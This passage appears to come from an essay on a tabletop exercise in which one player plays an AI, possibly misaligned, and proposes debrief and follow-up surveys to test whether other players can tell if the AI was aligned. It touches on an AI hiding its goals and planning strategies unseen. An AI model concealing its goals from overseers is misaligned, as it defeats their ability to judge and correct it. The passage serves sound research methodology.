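Debrief surveys would reveal some of what the players were thinking. Before revealing the AI's goals, the facilitator could ask everyone else how likely they think it is that the AI was aligned. Over many games, those estimates would show whether people can tell if an AI is aligned. When players say 80%, the AI should turn out to be aligned about 80% of the time. The facilitator could also ask the AI player which plans they considered and rejected, and why. The answers might have explained why no player tried the strategies that a reader later suggested for Agent-4.

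A second survey some months later would show whether the exercise had a lasting effect on the players' views. In the persuasion experiments, most of the effect faded within months, so the views players report right after the exercise may not last. A follow-up with everyone who took part would also show how unusual the two participants who changed careers were.
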